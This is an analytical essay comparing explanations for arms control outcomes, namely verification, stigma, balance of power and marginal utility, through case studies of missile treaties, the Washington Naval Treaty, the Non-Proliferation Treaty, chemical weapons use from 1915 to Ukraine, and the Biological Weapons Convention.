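Integration matters because, when a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one item can learn about many others. For example, inspectors looking for armed drones in a civilian factory might see trade secrets about commercial drones and discover how many military drones the country could build in a war.

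Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform, which gave them 24. Some changed category over time, so they count 29 episodes.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. 2 episodes: long-range missiles since 1970 and early space technology | Moderate prospects, with few or restricted inspections. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
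| **Hard to distinguish** | Moderate prospects, with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but the inspections would reveal more than those states can safely disclose. They say this is why Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. The only arms control agreement they find in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their argument because it has serious verification problems.

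That choice shows a weakness in the test. Vaynman and Volpe predict how severe the obstacles to a deal will be, not just whether states sign one, so either a missing treaty or a flawed one can support their theory. They also score each technology only as high or low on each feature, so judging a borderline case differently could move it to another box. But they examined every technology on their list instead of picking favourable examples, which few other studies of arms control have done.

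For technologies in the dead zone, they advise limiting what states do with them instead of who has them. Outsiders can often see the effects of an attack even when they cannot inspect the tools behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done. Cyber norms look more promising on the verification view than on the utility view, because a state might keep its tools and still agree not to use them on certain targets.

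### Missiles and space launchers

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main facilities of the Soviet space programme, but a 1962 intelligence estimate noted that the space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". Analysts could not tell from a satellite photograph of a rocket on a pad which programme the rocket belonged to. The Americans therefore asked for extensive inspections of both missile and space-launch sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

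Over the next few years, space launchers and missiles became less alike. Launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads. They still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of equipment. Missiles went into hardened underground silos, which no space programme needed. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments signed the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 without them.

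Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that improved cameras contributed little, because the 1971 estimate attributed the difference to the rockets and their launch sites. The two explanations are compatible, since a sharper picture and a more distinctive object both raise the chance of detection, but the 1971 estimate favours the second.

Verification is harder to separate from the other views. In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union well behind. By 1972 it had roughly caught up, and each side had far more warheads than it needed to destroy the other's cities. Someone who believed in parity or diminishing returns would therefore also have predicted failure in 1964 and success in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity made a deal more attractive, but argue that it cannot explain why the earlier talks broke down over inspections.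 This is a fair point if the Soviet objections to inspections were sincere, but a government that disliked the terms of the freeze could also have used inspections as an excuse.

### Their objection to explanations from military advantage

Vaynman and Volpe argue that military advantage cannot fully explain why states refuse arms limits. If states refused limits only on weapons that promised an advantage, they should accept limits on weapons that are expensive or make war more likely, but they often don't. An explanation based only on military features also leaves out economic reasons for refusing a limit, such as harm to a civilian industry.

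This is a good objection to the claim that states keep valuable weapons and give up the rest, but it is weaker against a claim about the shape of returns. A weapon can be expensive and dangerous for everyone while each further unit still adds enough to be worth building. Testing that would require estimates of what the next unit adds, which their data set lacks.

They also leave out technologies that cannot serve as a weapon or platform by themselves, such as microprocessors, stealth, communications and cryptologic technology (making and breaking codes). They say that including these would have made their results look stronger, because most are hard to distinguish and widely used, and no agreements limit them. But they add that states would gain little from mutual restraint in these areas, so the lack of agreements may have nothing to do with inspections. Their evidence therefore doesn't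 cover encryption, although their two features describe it well.

### How a useful weapon becomes unthinkable

*Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald 1996) first discusses cases in which a state could have used nuclear or chemical weapons with little fear of retaliation in kind. The United States had a virtual monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years after 1945, during which it faced crises over Berlin, Korea, the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the Chinese coast, and the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Its leaders thought their conventional forces were weak and planned to rely increasingly on nuclear weapons, yet they did not use them. In 1991 the United States effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none, even though a small one might have worked well on a desert battlefield. Several armies also did not use gas against enemies who had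 none.

Price and Tannenwald explain this restraint partly by stigma. In their view, people come to see a weapon as illegitimate over time, and its physical effects do not determine whether they do. Most Americans supported the atomic bombings of 1945, which did less damage than the firebombing of Tokyo a few months earlier. The stigma grew after the much larger hydrogen bombs appeared. By the time she wrote *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald could describe nuclear use as "practically unthinkable", and she partly credited a worldwide antinuclear movement.

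The spread of the stigma is also hard to explain by military usefulness. It came to cover small battlefield weapons as well as bombs that could destroy a city. Plans for peaceful nuclear explosions also failed, although such explosions had practical uses. If governments had judged each device by what it could do, they would probably have treated a small warhead more like a large conventional bomb.

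Price and Tannenwald argue that stigma can make a weapon less useful, and they reject the idea that states ban only useless weapons. An army that never expects permission to use a weapon has little reason to train with it, stockpile it or plan around it, so the weapon may be of little use when war comes. This happened to some extent with gas before the Second World War. Stigma can also affect how leaders judge a weapon. American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as disproportionate, and this moral judgement contributed to their belief that the weapons had little military use.

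Stigma acts mostly as a fixed deduction from U(x), the total benefit of x units, at the first use. A state that breaks a taboo loses allies and reputation, but it probably loses less the tenth time than the first. Stigma should therefore support bans and do little for ceilings. Nobody thought the first warhead above New START's ceiling would be more shameful than the last one below it. Stigma against using a weapon also need not stop a state from owning it. The nuclear powers have kept their arsenals for as long as the taboo against nuclear use has existed.

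The evidence for stigma is hard to interpret because restraint usually has several causes. Price and Tannenwald themselves list a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effect, worry about allies and chance among the reasons American leaders held back. A stigma can also break down. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, studies General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against Japanese forces, and argues that people become willing to break a weapons taboo when it conflicts with another moral demand. The best test of stigma is a case where a weapon would clearly have helped, the enemy could not retaliate, and officials recorded their reasons for holding back.

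### Agreements between equals

Other writers look first at who is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former arms control official at the US State Department, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026) that every past bilateral agreement on strategic weapons came either when the rivals were roughly equal or after one had decided that it could not win. He expects no American-Chinese agreement on AI until one of those conditions holds. War on the Rocks has published a milder version of this argument, in which some agreements rest only partly on the acceptance of parity.

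McGuire has a good deal of evidence. SALT II, START and New START set equal limits for both sides. SALT I froze a Soviet lead in missiles but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. Under the lopsided INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while missiles launched from ships and aircraft, an American strength, were not covered. McGuire's explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded his country could not afford to go on competing. Gorbachev's fear of losing may explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, and the two sides may have been able to trust it because of the new inspection methods.

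"Overall parity" is loose enough to fit almost any deal. In SALT I it means more missiles on one side and more warheads on the other. McGuire also counts the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as an agreement between equals, although American officials were still defending US nuclear superiority a year later. He adds that both countries had already carried out many tests and collected the results. This sounds more like diminishing returns than parity, and the treaty let them keep testing underground.

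Parity does help explain why China has stayed out of nuclear arms control. In 2020 the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China perhaps fewer than 300. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), Beijing could have accepted equal numbers but Washington could not, and Beijing rejected a three-way deal with Washington and Moscow that would have limited Chinese forces. If both governments cared only about retaliation, the gap should have mattered less to them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether Cold War methods can work among three nuclear peers.

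Great powers may not want equality in any case. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that they have often used arms control to lock in their advantages. A government that is ahead will want a treaty to keep its lead, and a government that is behind will sign only if it expects to do worse without one.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty of 1922 is a good test because its limits were openly unequal. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by naming the warships he wanted the powers to scrap or stop building. Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to give up 66 capital ships, the most powerful warships of the time. Britain accepted the same limit as the United States, and Japan accepted a limit six-tenths as high.

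Britain and Japan both expected to lose a naval building race with the United States. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, quote Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, who thought the Americans "would outstrip us in the race". Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's navy, said "we are simply not up to it" about competing with them. For Japan, a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one was better than the smaller share it could expect without a treaty. This fits the second half of the parity claim, that a weaker state will sign if it expects to fall further behind.

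The balance of power explains less well why the United States stopped building when it could have won the naval race. Congress was pressing President Warren Harding to cut naval spending, and Senator William Borah had led a campaign for talks. The other governments were worried about money too. The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and Japan's prime minister welcomed the savings.

Verification helps to explain which weapons the powers limited. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription gave a country large numbers of trained men whom it could call up quickly, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. France would not accept limits on these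 forces without inspections. Britain would not accept inspections, because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen and made France doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany. Coe and Vaynman infer that inspections were the obstacle to an agreement, and the British cabinet papers they cite are strong evidence for this.

But verification does little to explain why the treaty system collapsed in the 1930s. Japan tried to hide some of its later construction, but a battleship was still very hard to conceal. Japan's opinion of the United States changed during the Depression, when its naval leaders decided that American wealth would not matter if Americans lacked the will to spend it on ships. They rejected the limits and walked out of a naval conference in London in 1936. President Franklin Roosevelt's restraint seemed to prove them right for a few years, but he then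 ordered a fleet far larger than anything Japan could build.

The Japanese decision supports the balance-of-power view, if "balance" means the balance leaders expect. It also partly fits the utility view, because an extra battleship was worth more to Japan if the Americans were not going to build one in reply. But the value of battleships had not otherwise changed much, and someone who knew only the shape of the curve in 1922 could not have predicted when the collapse would come.

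### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is even less equal, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts only ten states that have made no treaty commitment to do without nuclear weapons, and five of those are the recognised nuclear powers.

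Anyone who thinks that arms control requires equality has to explain the NPT's unequal terms. McGuire can reply that he was writing about agreements between two rivals, which the NPT is not. Some historians say that Washington and Moscow worked together to impose the treaty on weaker countries, while others say that those countries won concessions in return for joining. Power plays a large role in both accounts. But anyone who expects equal terms between rivals and unequal terms for everyone else needs to define a rival. West Germany, for example, was a serious military power on the front line of the Cold War, yet it signed as a state without nuclear weapons.

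The NPT is also hard for the utility view to explain. A first nuclear weapon can transform a weak country's security, so members should be strongly tempted to build one, yet most have never tried. Vaynman and Volpe attribute part of this success to nuclear technology having few uses, even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors at a reactor therefore learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial spying, but they raised no wider security fears. They also saw that Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

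Baker finds that the older inspection system, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures. This record suggests that verification can protect a ban on a very valuable weapon, although alliances and the stigma on nuclear weapons may have reduced the number of states that wanted one. The treaty's members are now less united, and Perry World House reports that their 2026 review conference ended without agreement.

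*The Purposes of Arms Control* may explain why no single view accounts for all these treaties. Successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, so two governments can sign the same text for different reasons. The four views still disagree on particular points, and some cases can help decide between them.

| Point of disagreement | Marginal utility | Verification | Stigma | Balance of power | Case |
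|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do rivals accept a ceiling? | When more weapons add little | When each can count the other's weapons safely | No clear prediction | When they are equal, or one expects to lose | Missile talks, 1964 to 1972 |
| Can a ban hold if the first weapon is very valuable? | Rarely | Yes, if inspections expose little else | Yes, if states think the weapon illegitimate | Yes, if strong states can impose it | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
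| What makes a limit collapse? | The next step becomes worth more | Cheating becomes harder to catch | The stigma weakens or meets a stronger moral demand | One side decides that it can win | Washington Naval Treaty |
| Will a state use a weapon on an enemy who cannot reply in kind? | Yes, if it adds enough | No clear prediction | Rarely, if the weapon carries a stigma | Yes, if it helps to win | Chemical weapons |
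| Can a ban hold without inspections? | Yes, if the first step is worth little | Only if outsiders can spot violations by themselves | Yes | Only while no side expects to gain by leaving | Biological weapons and blinding lasers |
| Can states limit the use of tools that nobody can inspect? | No, if each use brings a new gain | Possibly, because the effects are visible | Yes, if states condemn the behaviour | Only if the strongest states benefit | Cyber norms |

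## Chemical weapons: low battlefield value, or fear and stigma

Armies used gas against each other throughout the second half of the First World War, and almost none have done so on that scale since. A few governments have kept using it, mostly against people without masks. This history fits explanations based on low battlefield value, stigma and reciprocity, so the useful cases are the ones where their predictions differ.

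### Gas and masks, 1899 to 1918

In 1899, before any army had used gas on a large scale, delegates at The Hague agreed to give up "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting. Scharre and Lamberth point out that it did not ban gas released from canisters, a gap Germany exploited in its early attacks.

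At Ypres in April 1915, German forces released chlorine against French and Algerian troops who had no masks. Many fled, leaving a gap of several miles in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it fully. The advantage of surprise did not last, because Allied soldiers had makeshift masks within days. Over the next two years, armies issued proper respirators and trained men to put them on quickly.

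Common estimates for the First World War are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 gas deaths, roughly 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. Russia, whose troops got good masks late, may account for more than half of the gas deaths, though its records are poor. American records, which are better, show about 70,000 gas casualties, more than a quarter of all American battle casualties. About 2 per cent of those men died, compared with about a quarter of men hit by other weapons. The Americans arrived after the respirator was introduced, so their figures show how gas affected troops who had one.

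Masks made chemical weapons less useful, but it is less clear that they changed the shape of the utility curve. If a mask stops nine-tenths of the harm, the first thousand shells and the tenth thousand both lose nine-tenths of their effect, so the whole curve drops but does not necessarily flatten any sooner.

Generals also kept using gas after soldiers had masks. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* mentions an estimate that 40 per cent of artillery shells carried gas by the end of the war. Even if that is too high, armies were firing more gas at enemies who had masks and could fire it back. This counts against the view that low military value or fear of retaliation is enough to produce restraint. The generals may have overrated gas, or they may have used it for purposes other than killing.

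### Devereaux's case that gas is not worth using

The military historian Bret Devereaux makes the best case that gas has low battlefield value compared with other munitions in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog. Judging by casualties in the First World War, he thinks a ton of high explosive was more effective than a ton of gas even then. Protection against gas is also cheap. He estimates that a modern mask and suit costs $500 to $600 per soldier, less than a rifle, whereas no soldier can wear anything that stops a one-ton bomb.

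He then turns to tactics. Modern armies survive heavy firepower by hiding, spreading out and moving fast, which the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the "modern system". It requires expensive equipment and junior officers who can decide for themselves. Gas that lingers on the ground hinders an army trying to advance across it. Armies that lack the money or training for the modern system, or whose rulers don't trust their officers, tend to dig in, and gas still works against them. But a modern army can beat them without gas. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers killed in action and Iraq lost more than 25,000. Gas is therefore useful mainly to a weak army fighting another weak army, or to a government that wants to terrorise civilians.

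Devereaux calls this a question of value against replacement, which is close to marginal military utility because he asks what gas would add to an arsenal that already contains explosives. His answer is about going from no gas to some, so it is relevant to a ban but not to a ceiling on quantity.

Devereaux also draws evidence from the Cold War. Both superpowers stockpiled gas and looked for a use for it. American planners treated it mainly as a step toward nuclear war, and in 1969 President Nixon ruled out using it first. Soviet planners saw it as a stopgap if they ran out of small nuclear weapons. They lost interest during the 1980s, when a war with NATO seemed more likely than it had for years, and Devereaux infers that they had stopped believing the weapon was useful. He may be right, but the two countries still had nearly 70,000 tonnes between them to declare in the 1990s. They may have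 kept it to deter each other, in which case reciprocity mattered too.

### The value of making an enemy wear a mask

Scharre and Lamberth consider gas more useful than Devereaux does because it burdens soldiers with fighting in masks. Devereaux counts the price of the gear but not this burden, which would be greatest for an army that depends on speed.

However, the benefit probably has a threshold return. Once soldiers expect gas, they carry masks and put them on at the first alarm, so further attacks add much less. The benefit also shrinks if the enemy replies in kind, since both armies then have to fight in masks. On this argument, a state has a good reason to use gas against an enemy that can't retaliate, and a weaker one against an enemy that can. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that most states think the advantage is not worth the extra suffering and the risk of retaliation.

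### Non-use in the Second World War

Most people expected the next war to be a gas war. Britain gave masks to its whole population, and nearly every major power stockpiled gas, typically tens of thousands of tons. Yet the main European armies did not use gas against each other in battle on any significant scale.

Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation explains this. The countries involved were already bombing cities, Germany and the Soviet Union were murdering civilians, and he can't imagine Stalin holding back a war-winning weapon with German troops close to Moscow. This is convincing, but only as evidence that nobody thought gas would win the war. A leader can think a weapon useful and still hold back because the harm from the enemy's retaliation would outweigh the gain.

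In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his planners to calculate whether using gas would help Britain militarily, and said it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against using it, partly because Germany might gas British cities in return. Their advice supports both fear of retaliation and low military value as explanations for restraint, while Churchill's request suggests that stigma had little influence on him.

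The choice of victims also fits the reciprocity explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, where neither opponent could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth add that Nazi Germany, which killed people with gas on an enormous scale, never used it against a power that could retaliate. But Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers also had few masks, which made gas more effective against them, so the utility view also predicts its use there.

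Richard Price, who wrote a history of the gas taboo, argues that the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed, because it set gas apart from other weapons before anyone knew how well gas worked. In BackStory, he says this distinction affected American budgets before the Second World War. President Roosevelt believed the United States was not supposed to use gas, so requests for money failed and officers felt unready to start a gas war. This lack of preparation could explain restraint early in the war better than restraint in 1944, when the stockpiles were full.

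The Pacific war is the best evidence for stigma. On Iwo Jima in 1945, Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels that shells and bombs could hardly reach, and nearly 7,000 Americans died. Japan had little ability to hit American cities with gas, and the United States was not bound by the Geneva Protocol, which it did not ratify until 1975. But Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and American forces kept that promise after his death, although General Marshall proposed breaking it. The evidence is limited because Japan could still have gassed America's Chinese allies, and because the war ended before an invasion of Japan made the choice harder.

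### From the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors and, as Lena Trabucco notes for the Hoover Institution, did not restrict stockpiling or transfer. The powers that had reserved the right to retaliate in kind needed stockpiles to make that threat credible.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, give up both the weapons and the right to reply in kind. An attacker therefore has to fear sanctions, bombing or isolation instead of gas. The convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

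Members must declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that the weapons have been destroyed. They also visit civilian plants that handle chemicals on the convention's lists. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, although none did in the convention's first 25 years. In Vaynman and Volpe's classification, military uses of chemical technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology is narrowly used. They would therefore expect states to tolerate intrusive visits, and states mostly have.

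Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, completing the destruction of all declared stockpiles. This is a deep limit by Downs and colleagues' standard, because states got rid of weapons they already had. Devereaux reads it as evidence that the great powers expect never to need gas. That is probably right, but inspections also made the decision safer, because a government that thinks gas has some small value can still give it up if it is confident that its rivals are doing the same.

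### Iraq and Syria

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol decades before it invaded Iran in 1980. When the invasion stalled, the Iraqi army used gas to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to prepare its own attacks. Iran was so short of equipment that some of its soldiers reportedly had neither rifles nor gas masks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. Foreign governments did little to punish Iraq for the gas attacks on Iranian troops or on Halabja.

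Saddam Hussein, who had used gas against Iran, still had it in 1991 but did not use it against the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait. The coalition's troops had masks and suits, and their governments had nuclear weapons and had warned him of severe consequences. We can't tell from the contrast with Iran whether the masks or the warnings made the difference.

Syria had even less to fear from its victims. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who fired the rockets. Facing the threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

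The attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia blocked the renewal of the joint investigation, so the OPCW's members set up an Investigation and Identification Team within the organisation. The team blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks, including one with chlorine at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW.

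Syria had also kept some weapons. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors in. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified in August 2026 that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared bombs from Assad's rule. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*, Syria's UN envoy calls the work the country's first destruction process since the change of government. Inspections can thus remove most of an arsenal and still leave enough to attack civilians.

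Devereaux attributes Assad's use of gas to his poor alternatives as well as his victims' lack of protection. The Syrian air force was short of modern bombs and often dropped barrels packed with explosives and scrap metal. The army was short of soldiers and fought long sieges, including one in Aleppo that lasted years. Gas added more to that arsenal than it would have to an American one.

He also guesses that Assad didn't expect using gas to isolate him any further, and says a government that relied more on foreign support might have decided differently. Here he concedes a good deal to the stigma explanation. If he is right, two armies with the same weapons and the same enemy could make different choices because one has more foreign support to lose.

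Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), an interview with the journalist Zach Dorfman, describes a shift in the use of chemical weapons since 1918, from wars between great powers to attacks on the weak. The weaker people were, the more likely a state was to gas them.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine fits this pattern less well, because Ukraine has a large and capable army. Most of the evidence concerns CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use it on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, but soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from something deadlier, and "no gas" is a simpler rule than "no lethal gas".

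The OPCW has tested samples at Ukraine's request. For its first report, OPCW (2024), laboratories found CS in samples from an incident on 20 September 2024 at a border guard position near the village of Illinka. Two more reports followed by June 2025. The later one, OPCW (2025), describes CS in grenades and soil and traces of it on the remains of a drone. None of the three reports assigned blame. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organisation's explanation that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

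Ukraine's own report on the Illinka incident, published on 17 November 2026, was the first to tie the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, but Russia's envoy said the post was fabricated (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, but this confirmation was not an endorsement of the conclusion. Thirty-four countries and the European Union nonetheless called on Russia to stop (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*).

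Ukraine says it has recorded about 14,000 attacks with tear gas and toxic chemicals since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. Nobody independent has checked most of these cases. Ukraine earlier told the OPCW of more than 6,900 cases between February 2023 and February 2025, with three deaths. If those figures are roughly right, Russian troops are not using gas mainly to kill.

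Western intelligence agencies think the aim of Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons is to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches so that Russian forces can shoot them, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). In 2024, the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and suggested that it wanted to "dislodge Ukrainian forces from fortified positions" (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

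This use of gas supports Scharre and Lamberth more than Devereaux. His essay deliberately leaves out non-lethal agents, but they can make conventional weapons more effective, which a count of gas deaths doesn't measure. His distinction between mobile and static armies still helps explain why gas has a use on a static front that it would not have in a fast-moving war, since trenches protect soldiers from explosives.

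Stigma may explain why the two sides behave differently. Ukrainian soldiers also face dug-in troops, and tear gas is not hard to get, but Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that its forces do not use it. If that is true, fear of losing Western support is a likely reason, since Ukraine depends on countries that take the ban seriously. Russia has less goodwill to lose in those countries. According to Chemistry World, Britain has imposed sanctions on Russian troops over the attacks and says that Russian forces openly admitted using hazardous chemicals. These sanctions are small compared with the others on Russia.

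### Where violations cluster

| Where | Did the targets have protection? | Could they reply in kind? | Was gas used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1916–18 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, heavily, by both sides |
| Ethiopia and China, 1935–45 | Little | No | Yes |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Not between the main armies |
| Pacific islands, 1945 | Some | Barely | No |
| Iran and Iraqi Kurdistan, 1980s | Little | Barely | Yes |
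| Coalition forces, 1991 | Yes | Yes, or with something worse | No |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Almost none | No | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2022–26 | Some | Yes, with tear gas | Yes, mainly tear gas |

Violations since 1918 have been concentrated against people without protection, as the utility view predicts. But those people usually couldn't retaliate either, so the pattern supports reciprocity almost as well. The use of gas on the Western Front counts against both explanations, unless armies learned only from that war how little gas would achieve. American restraint in the Pacific is hard to explain without stigma or Roosevelt's personal opposition to gas.

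The record is also better evidence about the level of utility than about its shape. Masks made gas less effective and better weapons made it less necessary, and both reduced the value of a first violation of the ban. Nobody has measured how the value of gas changed as stockpiles grew. The ban now looks weakest for tear gas, which gives soldiers a real advantage in trench warfare, kills few people directly and has so far brought Russia little extra punishment.

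## Biological weapons: one treaty, two estimates of value

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons and promised to destroy its stocks. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had decided to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both countries had thousands of nuclear weapons, and both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

According to the utility view, this ban should hold only among states that expect very little military value from their first usable weapon. It would be circular to treat Washington's decision to stop as evidence that it expected little, and Moscow's decision to continue as evidence that it expected a lot. A fair test needs evidence of what each government believed before it decided.

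### The American renunciation

President Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons in May 1969, and every relevant agency took part over the next six months. Diplomats wanted a quick answer, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would struggle if the policy stayed unsettled, according to a summary in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

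Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar who studied the decision, reported that the review found no compelling military advantage in the American programme. Disease takes days to disable anyone, which is too slow for most battles. Its effects are hard to predict, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own troops or allies. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

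Nuclear weapons were also a substitute for biological weapons. The United States could already destroy an enemy's cities and could threaten to do so if anyone attacked it with disease. Nixon's speechwriter, William Safire, recalled asking whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

This can't be the whole explanation, because a nuclear threat could deter gas attacks too, yet Nixon kept the chemical stockpile as a deterrent. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) dropped the combined term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and set a separate policy for each. Gas acts quickly and stays closer to its target, so it had some use in battle that germs lacked. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to keep the option of using germs.

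Tucker's *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that American planners also feared hostile poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale, so Tucker describes the renunciation as a misleading message, meant to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth the effort. He adds that Nixon was facing heavy criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam, which giving up biological weapons may have helped to answer with little military loss.

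If Tucker is right, Nixon's public statements are poor evidence of how useful he thought biological weapons were. A cheap weapon that kills many people can be worth little to a country with a large nuclear arsenal and a lot to a country without one. The first country gains if the second never realises how useful the weapon would be to it. The low American estimate was of what biological weapons would add to the rest of the US arsenal, so we can't infer from it whether a larger stockpile would have brought rising or diminishing returns.

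### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already abandoned its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to cover such weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union objected at first but changed its position in 1971, and it negotiated the final text with the United States. The treaty bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons.

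The convention has no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft, but Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan say the draft never included it. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia can each veto any action.

The United States had already decided to end its biological weapons programme, so the treaty required almost no further change. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to close a programme that dated from 1928. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the treaty was therefore shallow for the United States and deep for the Soviet Union.

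### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its biological weapons programme by the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. The new programme was meant to use genetic engineering to make germs more useful to an army than natural ones. It spanned the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used the ordinary biotechnology industry as cover. Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, gives a workforce of 65,000.

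Much of the capacity was in reserve. At least seven factories were ready to start mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year. The Soviet Union was therefore preparing for a breakout while already violating the treaty.

The purpose of the weapons is less clear. The defence ministry's records remain secret, and the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 begin in 1986. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies largely on former Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to see war plans. Many of them thought the target was China. Zilinskas also reconstructs possible uses against the West. After a nuclear war, disease could kill American survivors and slow the country's recovery. In a more limited war, it could disable the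 people running ports, airfields and depots while leaving the facilities intact for advancing Soviet troops.

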